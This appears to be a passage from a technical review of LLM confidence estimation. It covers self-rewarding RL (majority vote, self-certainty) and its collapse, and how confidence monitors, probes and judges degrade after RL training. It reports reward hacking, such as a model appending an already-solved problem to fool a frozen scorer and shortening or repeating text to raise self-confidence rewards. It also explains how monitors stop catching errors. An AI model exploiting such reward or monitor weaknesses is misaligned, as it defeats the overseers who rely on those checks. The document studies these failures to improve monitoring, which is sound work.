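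A model can also be asked to judge its own answer, which doesn't require its sampled answers to vary. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-14B labeled 89.7% of its answers as true, and the resulting score was worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.427.

Ciosek and colleagues propose a Bayesian estimator that combines samples with token probabilities. It uses the fact that a meaning's probability is at least the total probability of the distinct sampled answers that express it. If ten samples repeat one short answer with a probability of 0.98, all other meanings together have a probability of at most 0.02. If the samples are ten different sentences with a combined probability of 0.05, other meanings could still be common, so the estimated entropy is higher.

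The estimator can therefore distinguish between questions that simple counting scores the same. Ciosek and colleagues found it useful even with a single sample, where counting always gives an entropy of zero, and it needed 59% as many samples as the standard method to reach the same AUROC. But it requires access to sequence probabilities, and it can't recover uncertainty that reward training has removed from them. If the model has become 98% certain of a wrong answer, the entropy estimate will be low.

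#### Samples from another model

A team that kept an earlier checkpoint could sample from that instead. The SFT checkpoint is more promising than the base model. In Liu's tests, the base model's answers varied so much that nearly every question looked uncertain. Even the Zephyr lineage's SFT checkpoint averaged 8.63 groups in ten samples, though grouping short answers by meaning would probably lower that number.

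The larger problem is that an earlier checkpoint's entropy measures that checkpoint's uncertainty, not the trained model's. It will falsely flag answers to questions that the model has since learned to answer, and it will miss errors that training introduced. Counting how many of the earlier checkpoint's samples match the trained model's answer would at least make the score depend on the answer being checked. This report cites no published test of either version, so a team would have to validate it on labeled questions first.

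Samples from an unrelated model could serve the same purpose. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models converge on different solutions, so a mix of responses from two models included more correct solutions than responses from either model alone. If models also differ in their errors, disagreement between two models could expose a mistake that one model repeats consistently. It would still miss any misconception that both models learned from similar training data.

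## Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Developers can also use a model's own confidence as the reward. They sample several responses to a question, score each one by the model's probabilities or by its agreement with the others, and train the model to make the high-scoring responses more likely. This doesn't require known correct answers, so it is attractive where checking is slow or expensive. But each update changes the probabilities used to compute the next reward, so errors in the model's confidence can grow as training continues.

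### Five rewards and what they assume

The main formulas come from the catalog in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). In the table, $p_t$ is the model's next-token distribution at step $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and $G$ is the number of responses to the question.

| Reward | Method that uses it | Score of response $y$ |
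|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Intuitor | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)$ |
| Negative token entropy | EM-RL, RENT | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ |
| Sequence probability | RLSC | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ |
| Majority vote | TTRL | 1 if $y$ gives the most common answer among the $G$ responses, otherwise 0 |
| Semantic grouping | EMPO | Share of the $G$ responses that have the same meaning as $y$ |

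A common variant is the logarithm of the sequence probability, divided by $T$. Papers often call this "trajectory-level entropy", but "average log-probability" is a plainer name.

The first three rewards assume that, among responses to the same question, those with higher confidence are more often right. When Taubenfeld and colleagues tested a token-probability score, the right response scored higher in only 62% of right/wrong pairs. These rewards also count every token, so they depend on wording and formatting as well as on the answer.

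Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it mostly reflects how close to zero the model sets the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. In a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. If the probabilities are instead 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the next token is a coin flip and the entropy rises to 0.70, but self-certainty also rises, to 3.57, so the two rewards rank these distributions in opposite orders.

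Majority voting and semantic grouping rely on the most common answer usually being right. Suppose that five of eight responses to a math problem give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. Majority voting gives each response that answers 12 a reward of 1 and the others 0. Semantic grouping gives each response a reward equal to the share of responses with the same answer, which is 0.625 for 12, 0.25 for 15 and 0.125 for 9. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages under voting are 0.77 for 12 and −1.29 for the other two answers. Under grouping, they are 0.76 for 12, −1.07 for 15 and −1.68 for 9. Both methods therefore reinforce 12 about equally, whether or not it is right.

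Voting works only when a program can extract and compare the answers. It suits math but not code, because two pieces of code can do the same thing with different text. Grouping answers by meaning works on free text, but it is subject to the same grouping errors as semantic entropy.

Even when the vote picks a wrong answer, some responses get the correct reward. Suppose three of eight responses give the same wrong answer, two give the right one, and the other three each give a different wrong answer. The vote wrongly rewards the first three and wrongly gives no reward to the next two. The last three get 0, as they would with an answer key. He and colleagues call the share of responses that get the same reward as they would with an answer key the "reward accuracy", which is 3/8 here.

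### Why repeated voting locks in the first majority

He and colleagues prove where majority voting leads if a developer keeps repeating it on one question. Each round samples responses, gives a reward of 1 to those with the most common answer, and updates the model. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the majority answer after $k$ rounds. If every update reached the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, with the penalty measured from the latest model, each round would multiply the odds of that answer by the same factor:

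$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, the most common answer is wrong and has a probability of 40%, and the right answer has 35%.

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 93% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 97% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

According to the theorem, $p_k$ approaches 1. Responses that give the first majority answer keep their original relative probabilities, and the probability of every other response goes to zero.

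The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same in every round and that training keeps making progress. As stated, it requires only that $p_k$ rise each time, but $p_k$ could do that forever and still level off at, say, 0.7. The proof uses the stronger condition that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update.

Real updates are much smaller than those in the table. He et al. trained a model on each of four math problems separately, with 1,024 samples per round. The majority answer's share started at 7% to 15% and reached 18% to 40% after ten updates and at least 98.5% after 50. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same throughout.

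The result also depends on measuring the KL penalty from the latest model. If the penalty were measured from the original model, as in ordinary RLHF, the probability of the wrong answer in the example would stop rising at 64%. He and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main runs. In one test they added a penalty with $\beta=0.005$, which delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. By the same formula, a penalty that small allows the log-odds to rise by roughly 200, so the test is little evidence about whether a much stronger penalty would work. A stronger penalty would also limit the gains.

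Such training typically uses eight samples per question, so the assumption of a stable majority is doubtful. When two answers are almost equally likely, chance helps determine which one the model ends up trained to give. For example, if a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one in about 36% of batches of eight and ties with it in another 16%.

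Another experiment in the same paper doesn't fit the theorem. He and colleagues used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without their answers. Before training, a majority vote over 1,024 samples got 50.8% right. If the model had converged on those majority answers, its accuracy would have ended near 50.8%, but single responses averaged 68.1% afterward. The majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on a net of about five problems. The theorem treats each question separately, but in a real network, training on one problem can change the answer to another.

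The theory is less complete for the other rewards. He and colleagues sketch a proof that the same feedback loop arises whenever more probable responses always get higher rewards. Self-certainty doesn't have this property, as the four-token example suggests. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that rewards based on self-certainty, token entropy and average log-probability all lower the model's entropy, under the same simplifying assumption as Cui and colleagues' entropy formula.

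### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with rewards based on the true answers. At first, the majority-vote run scored as well as or better than the other run on three sets of competition problems. Later, its sampled answers continued to agree more often, but the rewards became less accurate and the test scores fell.

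The researchers tried different temperatures, batch sizes, KL penalties and numbers of samples for five rewards, and nearly every setting eventually degraded. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Drawing more samples per question makes the vote more reliable but sped up the collapse. With 32 samples, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for a full pass.

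Much of the early gain can come from learning the required format. Zhang and colleagues counted the answers of Qwen2.5-3B to 500 math problems as they trained it on its own confidence:

| Training step | Right, in the required format | Right, in another format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong answers.)

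Under a grader that accepts only the required format, the model would score 28 more right answers after 20 steps, although it solved two fewer problems. After 40 steps, the score was back where it started, and the model solved 30 fewer problems. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Intuitor, reports an extreme case. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, answered only 0.2% of grade-school problems correctly because it responded to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. After training on self-certainty, it answered 71% correctly. The improvement is useful to users, but most of it can't be new mathematical skill.

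The AIME result above suggests that format explains only part of the gain. Zhao and colleagues also rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for its confidence on math problems only, and its score on a set of programming problems rose from 9.3% to 15.3%. When they used GRPO with true answers instead, the score was 8.5%.

To see whether self-reward corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained a model on one math problem at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 of 25 runs, the model's most likely answer stayed right or wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. Two runs changed a wrong answer to a right one, and one did the reverse. The outcome depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually right.

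They then trained on six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right, but these were the same two that had changed when it trained on them directly. The model's confidence on both already pointed to the right answer, so they were unusually favorable tests of whether sharpening carries over to other problems.

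#### Training on few problems

Majority-vote training was more stable on small sets of problems. He and colleagues ran it for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. The researchers suggest that a small set leads the model to memorize answers without changing its general behavior. Consistent with this, the model's KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

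One experiment trained on 32 problems chosen because the initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was wrong, yet accuracy on two competition sets had improved. A wrong vote still gives a reward of 0 to unfinished responses and stray answers, so it can teach a model to finish its work. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, a 2026 paper on majority-vote rewards, looks for the explanation in whether the reward errors across the whole batch have a shared component. If they don't, the errors from different problems should largely cancel out in the update.

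These results favor TTRL's original use, adapting a model to a small set of questions it has to answer anyway. But the limit of 128 problems comes from tests with one small model, one reward and 600 steps. With other rewards on 279 programming problems, responses still became much shorter after about 70 steps.

### How each reward fails

The rewards fail in different ways because each has its own shortcut. He and colleagues compared five of them on the same base model:

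- Sequence probability made responses very short, because every extra token lowers the product.
- Token entropy and average log-probability led to repetition, because a model can predict repeated text almost perfectly and each repeated token raises the average.
- Self-certainty and majority voting degraded more slowly and didn't collapse within one pass through the data. A vote depends only on the final answer, so padding a response doesn't raise its reward.

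He and colleagues expect that dividing by length would reduce the first problem. The results for code are less encouraging. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems. They tested four rewards, each averaged over the response: self-certainty, token entropy, log-probability and the gap between the two most likely tokens. Under all four, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO with real test cases. The responses also became more repetitive.

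Averaging removes the automatic penalty on length, but it still rewards leaving out uncertain passages. Long reasoning contains many of these, such as the points where the model considers another approach. Zhang and colleagues found that words like "but" and "wait" became less frequent during self-reward, falling from 5.4% to 3.4% of the text in one model. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, started from a model that wrote short solutions and found that rewarding self-certainty made its responses longer. The direction of the change seems to depend on how the model wrote before.

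As with math, performance on code improved early in training. The model trained on the token-entropy reward scored 16.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% for the GRPO model after 100. Its score then declined, and the score of the model trained on self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200.

Rewarding self-certainty doesn't reliably make a model decline gradually either. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on math problems fell to zero in both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They ranked each response's tokens by certainty and trained separate models on different parts of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth of tokens produced fast gains that later disappeared, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement.

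They therefore designed a stricter reward. It compares two responses at several points in their certainty rankings, and a response earns 1 only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. On Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy over 12 benchmarks rose from 39.2% at the start of training to 45.3% at the end. The best checkpoint with ordinary self-certainty reached 43.5%, and GRPO with true answers 43.8%. A reward without answers can't be more accurate than the answer key, so its advantage over GRPO must come from something else, such as better formatting or a GRPO setup that could have been improved. The gains last longer, but this doesn't show that they would last indefinitely.

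### Whether earlier training spoils the reward

Reward training could weaken these signals in two ways. First, it makes answers more alike. If all eight samples agree, majority voting gives them the same reward, so GRPO has no learning signal. This happens 1.7% of the time when the most likely answer has a probability of 0.6, 66% of the time at 0.95, and 92% at 0.99. Majority voting is therefore mostly useless, rather than harmful, for a heavily sharpened model.

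Rewards based on token probabilities are riskier because they almost never give two responses the same score, and GRPO magnifies even tiny score differences unrelated to correctness.

Experiments with different starting models give a mixed picture. He and colleagues trained these models with majority voting on the same math problems:

| Starting model | Earlier training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pretraining | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
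| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pretraining with extra math | Stable |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT on a reasoning model's output | Stable, with reward accuracy above 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Full post-training | All samples agree by step 180 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretraining | Collapse by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | SFT | Early gain, later collapse |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Full post-training | Last of the Llama models to collapse |

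The models that had only gone through SFT lasted longer than the general base models in both families. But fine-tuning may not be the reason, since the math-specialized Qwen base model was stable without it. The stable Qwen models had all been trained heavily on mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, another 2026 paper, reports results that fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed on science questions with both majority voting and self-certainty. The only stable combination was the math-specialized model trained on math with majority voting, and even that model collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty.

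SFT also doesn't protect a model against every reward. The distilled model that remained stable under majority voting on math shortened its responses to about 1,000 tokens when Jin and colleagues rewarded its token confidence on code.

The instruct models are the closest available evidence on reward-trained starting points, because their post-training usually mixes SFT with preference training or RL. In the table, one did no better than its base model and the other outlasted all its relatives. Zhang and colleagues, on the other hand, found that instruct models gained little or nothing from self-reward. To find out why, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruct version in different proportions and trained each mixture on self-certainty:

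| Weight of the instruct model | Token entropy before training | Result of self-reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | Clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Clear gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
| 1 | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

They conclude that self-reward needs high initial entropy. But mixing in the instruct model also improves the ability to follow a format, which accounts for much of the early gain. A model that already has this ability has less to learn, even if its confidence is as informative as before. He and colleagues add that the base models in their comparison started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner, so high entropy may predict a large early gain but not a lasting one. The time to collapse varies so much between models that He and colleagues propose it as a screening test for RL.

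The study by Lu and colleagues offers a more hopeful comparison, because it trained two finished models and a base model both with self-derived rewards and with true answers. These are average accuracies over 12 benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | Self-certainty | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (post-trained) | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 43.8% |
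| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 27.6% |

The finished models gained less than the base model, but they also gained less when rewarded for matching true answers. Majority voting worked almost as well as true answers on all three models, so post-training hadn't made agreement useless as a reward. Self-certainty did almost nothing for the Llama model. However, the figures for self-derived rewards come from the checkpoints with the best validation scores, and finding those checkpoints requires labeled questions. Without labeled questions, a team could train for too long and end up with a collapsed model.

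None of these studies tests the question directly by training versions of one model from before and after RLVR on their own confidence. Two of them measure whether confidence is still higher for right answers than wrong ones after GRPO. Zhao and colleagues found that it was on math problems, and that confidence separated right from wrong answers even better after training on self-certainty. But on code, Jin and colleagues found that confidence tracked correctness better after GRPO than after self-reward, which had raised confidence for right and wrong programs alike. They measured this at step 105, when the self-rewarded model had already collapsed, which may explain the disagreement.

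Both comparisons pool answers to different questions, so part of the separation may only reflect higher confidence on easy questions. A team with an RLVR-trained model should sample eight responses to each of a few hundred labeled questions, then measure how often all eight agree and how often a correct response scores higher than a wrong one to the same question. If the second figure is close to 50%, the reward does little to favor correct responses over wrong ones.

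### Frozen and updating scorers

A team that kept its base checkpoint could try to avoid the problem by scoring the trained model's responses with it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with self-certainty, comparing a run in which the fixed base model computed the scores with one in which the model in training scored its own responses.

The run with the frozen scorer failed after about 100 updates. The model learned to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. The base model assigned this text a high probability, so the score went up. Responses suddenly became longer, and accuracy collapsed. The run with the updating scorer remained stable.

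Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. It did in their run, but the later collapses reported by Lu and colleagues and by He and colleagues happened with updating scorers. The model can learn to exploit a frozen scorer's fixed weaknesses, while an updating scorer drifts with the model's errors. A base model that is well calibrated on ordinary answers can still give high scores to text written to exploit it, so calibration doesn't solve this problem.

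Freezing the majority answers instead of the scorer removes one loophole, since extra text can't change whether an answer matches a stored label, but the labels can still be wrong. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues sampled responses to 1,024 problems once and then made 1,024 updates with the rewards from those samples. Agreement with the stored majority answers reached 100%, while accuracy on three competition sets fell to zero. Normal training reuses old samples far less, so this test shows how badly such training can go wrong rather than how a careful run would turn out.

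### Asking the model to check its answers

Another option is to have the model check each answer and use its judgment as the reward. This relies on answers being easier to check than to find, rather than on the right answer being the most likely one. He et al. tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution takes search, but checking one takes only arithmetic.

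They trained the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on about 4,000 puzzles. Both models ended up more accurate than when the reward was average log-probability. Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped as the models found answers that their own checks wrongly accepted. It then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the share of puzzles they solved correctly kept rising.

Earlier post-training helped here. The post-trained Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy, already better than the base version's final result, and rose to more than 80%. It also worked with both checking prompts the researchers tried, while the base version worked with only one. Following the checking instructions matters more for this reward than preserving the original probabilities.

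Countdown is an easy case, though, because a few lines of code can check the arithmetic without error. Where such a program exists, a team should use it, since a wrong answer will fail the check however persuasive it is. Self-verification would be most valuable where no program can check the answer, but the evidence for it is weaker there. On questions about common misconceptions, the self-judgments that Liu tested did worse than chance. A model checking a factual claim from memory has to use the same knowledge that produced the mistake.

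## Monitoring a trained model by its confidence

A team usually builds a confidence monitor on one checkpoint. It picks or fits a score, tests it on questions with known answers, and sets a threshold. The model then goes through another round of training, but the monitor keeps the old score and threshold.

Monitoring by confidence can fail in three ways. First, the model's confidence scores may bunch near 1, so that almost nothing falls below the threshold. If the scores still rank outputs correctly, a new threshold fixes the monitor.

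The ranking may also decay, so that wrong answers no longer tend to score lower than right ones. No threshold can fix that.

Finally, if the score comes from a classifier that uses the model's activations or reasoning, training the model can change how those features relate to errors. A pattern that accompanied errors in the old model may accompany correct answers in the new one. This lowers the AUROC too, but refitting the classifier on new labels can restore it if the features still distinguish correct answers from errors.

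### Scores that bunch above the threshold

Suppose a team sets a threshold of 0.90 on a model whose confidence has a mean of 0.88 and a variance of 0.006. After GRPO, the mean is 0.98 and the variance 0.001, roughly as in Ma and colleagues' run. The alert rate depends on the whole distribution, so these figures are rough estimates from two assumed shapes:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
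| Mean confidence | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Share below 0.90, normal distribution | 60% | 0.6% |
| Share below 0.90, beta distribution | 53% | 3.4% |

The beta distribution is more realistic because it stays between 0 and 1, while the normal curve puts a quarter of the trained model's scores above 1. Under either distribution, a monitor that flagged more than half of all answers now flags at most a few in a hundred. If 40% of the answers are still wrong, the monitor would catch at most 34 of the 400 errors in 1,000 answers, even if every alert were a real error.

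A team can notice this without labels, because the alert rate drops sharply. It can also restore the old rate without labels by flagging a fixed share of answers, such as the lowest-scoring tenth. This keeps the reviewers' workload steady, but the team needs labels to find out how many errors the reviewers catch.

Confidence scores can bunch extremely tightly in guard models, which classify messages as safe or unsafe. After Yaldiz and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, its mean confidence on moderation data was so close to 100% that at most about one message in a thousand could have scored below 90%. A team that wanted to send doubtful messages to a larger model or a person would have sent almost none.

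*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar gap between accuracy and confidence. The guard models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers in its tests, but their confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), 0.0875. The paper also measures the share of all examples that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. This share is useful to track because a monitor that flags only predictions below 90% confidence would miss all of these errors.

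### Estimators fitted before agent training

In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a monitor still works after its model has changed. They used Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained with Search-R1, an RL method that teaches a model to search for documents as it reasons. They set up six confidence estimators on the base model and applied them to the trained model's trajectories, the complete records of its reasoning, searches and answers.

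The table gives the AUROC before and after RL on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and the average over four other question sets:

| Estimator | What it reads | Natural Questions | Four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS | Effect of small disturbances on hidden states | 0.745 → 0.491 | 0.732 → 0.444 |
| MICE, random forest | Predictions at intermediate layers, compared with the final one | 0.773 → 0.559 | 0.749 → 0.611 |
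| MICE, logistic regression | The same | 0.741 → 0.567 | 0.734 → 0.634 |
| HTC | Structure of the trajectory | 0.765 → 0.675 | 0.747 → 0.640 |
| DACA | Agreement with the base version | 0.659 → 0.656 | 0.668 → 0.647 |
| P(Sufficient) | Whether the evidence is enough to answer | 0.627 → 0.689 | 0.658 → 0.646 |

The estimators that use the model's internals lost the most. DACA and P(Sufficient) barely changed on average, but they started lower and ended only slightly above HTC and the better version of MICE. P(Sufficient) improved on Natural Questions but not on the other sets. The stability of DACA and P(Sufficient) is useful to a team that can't refit anything, but an AUROC of 0.65 is weak.

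On Qwen2.5-3B, CCPS did worse than chance with both RL algorithms tested, so a monitor using it would have sent right answers to review ahead of wrong ones. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CCPS kept AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.71 after RL. Both of those models had already been instruction-tuned, so the difference could come from that tuning as well as from the model's size or family.

The size of the drop also depends on the data used for fitting. After RL, the logistic-regression version of MICE scored 0.653 on Natural Questions when fitted on TriviaQA, another question set, and 0.567 when fitted on Natural Questions itself.

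#### Isolating the changed reasoning

RL changes what the model searches for, what it answers and how it reasons, and any of these could mislead an estimator. Ren and colleagues controlled for them one at a time. They first replaced the trained model's search results with the base model's. Then they kept only the questions on which both models had the same results and gave the same answer. Finally, they also replaced the trained model's reasoning with the base model's.

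| Estimator | AUROC lost, same search results | AUROC lost, same results and answers | AUROC lost, base reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.174 | 0.110 | 0.061 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.215 | 0.087 | 0.042 |
| CCPS | 0.255 | 0.133 | 0.118 |

When both models give the same answer, they are right and wrong on the same questions, so new kinds of errors can't explain the remaining loss. Restoring the old reasoning recovered about half of that loss for MICE but only 11% for CCPS. The rest probably comes from the changed weights, which can produce different activations even for identical text.

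The control for search results is less convincing because its AUROCs match the uncontrolled ones to three decimals for all three estimators. Either the replacement made no difference, or the table repeats the original figures.

### Answer stability after training

Agreement among resampled answers held up better as a signal. Ren and colleagues cut each trajectory off just before its final answer and sampled five short answers from there. They measured the fraction that matched the original answer, how concentrated the answers were, and how far the most common answer led the second. If four of the five samples match the original and one differs, these scores are 0.80, 0.69 and 0.60, and their average is 0.70.

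This average predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8, both before and after RL. In a separate test in the appendix, a logistic regression on the three scores, fitted on the base model, had an average AUROC of 0.68 on the trained model. This suggests the lower end of that range, but it is still higher than the average for any of the six estimators above. The five extra answers took about 46 tokens, compared with 5,824 for the whole trajectory.

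#### Adapting the monitor without new labels

Ren and colleagues used this signal to adapt an estimator without checking any of the trained model's answers. They first fitted a scorer on labeled trajectories from the base model. Its inputs were 64 numbers from the model's hidden states, 24 statistics about the trajectory and the three stability scores. They trained it to rank right answers above wrong ones and stable answers above unstable ones. Finally, they converted the score into a probability.

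After RL, they calculated a target for each unlabeled trajectory:

$$q=\frac{S_1+S_2+S_3+A}{4}$$

$S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the stability scores. $A$ measures how closely the trained model's sampled answers match the base model's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. They then added a small correction to the old score $s$:

$$\tilde{s}=s+a(e)$$

Here $e$ stands for the scorer's internal features and $a$ is a linear function. Training adjusts $a$ so that trajectories with clearly higher $q$ get higher scores, while a penalty on $(\tilde{s}-s)^2$ keeps the new scores close to the old ones. Everything else stays fixed.

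| Method | Average AUROC after RL |
|---|---|
| Best of the six existing estimators | 0.647 |
| Stability scores alone | 0.68 |
| New scorer, without adaptation | 0.704 |
| New scorer, with adaptation | 0.721 |

Adaptation therefore explains only 0.017 of the improvement. Most of the rest comes from giving the scorer information about stability, which the six earlier estimators didn't have. Adaptation also needs enough unlabeled questions. The AUROC fell to 0.631 with two questions and reached 0.716 with 64.

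Better ranking didn't guarantee calibrated probabilities. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the new method's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.009 on the base model and 0.120 after RL and adaptation. In the second case, setting a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is would need new labels.

A team that can label answers should first try refitting its confidence estimator. Ren and colleagues suggest that fitting other estimators may take tens of thousands of trajectories, but they fitted their own scorer on about 1,500 per dataset. They don't report how well a scorer refitted on 1,500 new labels after RL would work.

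#### When repeated sampling still helps

These results are consistent with the cases where all samples agree and repeated sampling provides no information. Unanimous answers were right more often than divided ones on the search agent's factual questions, but much less so on the common misconceptions Liu used to test Qwen3-14B.

Liu sampled complete answers to the original question, while Ren and colleagues kept the evidence and reasoning fixed when they sampled. Ren's method tests whether the evidence settles the answer, but it can't show that another search might have led to a different answer.

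Monitoring a model by its confidence also can't help much if the reasoning has already stated the answer, because the answer token is then nearly certain. If that token has a probability of 0.99, five samples of it would all agree about 95% of the time.

### Probes of hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from a model's activations. Probes for properties of the input seem to survive training better than the estimators above. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to recognize harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, one fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and one tuned to follow instructions. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the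 successors.

The thresholds were less reliable. At the default threshold, probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, while probes on the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning flagged 38% to 68%. Changing the data had a larger effect. A threshold that caught 90% of harmful requests in one collection caught only 19% to 34% in another.

Tsatsos couldn't test models trained by RL alone, because the available checkpoints had almost the same activations as their base models. But Ren and colleagues found clearly different representations after training their search agent. Knowing only that a model went through RL is therefore little help in predicting whether a probe still works.

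The position that a probe reads may matter more. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base and post-trained models that judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. In three model families, the internal states at the words of the text stayed very similar after post-training, scoring 0.97 to 0.999 on a similarity scale up to 1. At the position where the model produces its answer, the median similarity was only 0.65 to 0.85. The measure tends to be too high on small samples, so the contrast between the positions is more informative than the exact values.

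Information can also remain in the activations when the answers no longer reflect it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of GRPO on code. The model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe's accuracy showed no trend. The researchers refitted the probe during training, so the result supports refitting a monitor rather than keeping it fixed.

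A fixed probe can remain predictive through long training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe of correctness fitted at pretraining step 200,000 still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final pretraining checkpoint. The paper interprets this as a stable relation between hidden states and correctness. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that such a relation may not hold after RL, although the two studies used different probes and tasks.

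A team considering probes should first compare them with simpler scores. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) fitted probes to three models as they used tools under normal conditions, then tested the probes under attack. The probes had no consistent advantage over entropy, token probability or agreement between samples. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, all three simpler scores did better than the probes when the attack tried to override the system's instructions.

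### Judges as monitors

A team can also have a second model judge the outputs, but a post-trained judge's confidence may be very sensitive to the prompt. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% raises an ideal observer's log-odds of "AI" by 2.77. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, while the post-trained models in five of six families shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. A sentence in the judge's prompt about how common problems are could therefore push many cases across a fixed threshold. The post-trained models had gone through several kinds of post-training, so the result doesn't show what RL alone would do.

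One practical option is to fit the confidence score after all other training. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) describes a security classifier trained with 8,000 steps of GRPO. The developers then sampled four responses to each training example, marked them right or wrong, and trained a separate calibrator on the marked responses. This matches the calibrator to the final model. But the model was already trained on those examples and probably gets more of them right than new ones, so held-out examples would be safer.

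*Just Ask Jev* (2026) instead uses RL to train a judge to make calibrated decisions, and applies it to detecting alignment failures. Its review of earlier work finds that evaluations usually compare guard models or judges with others of the same type, which makes it hard for a team to choose between the two.

### Access to token probabilities

A monitor that reads token probabilities works only if the provider returns them, and several current interfaces don't. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities only with reasoning turned off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

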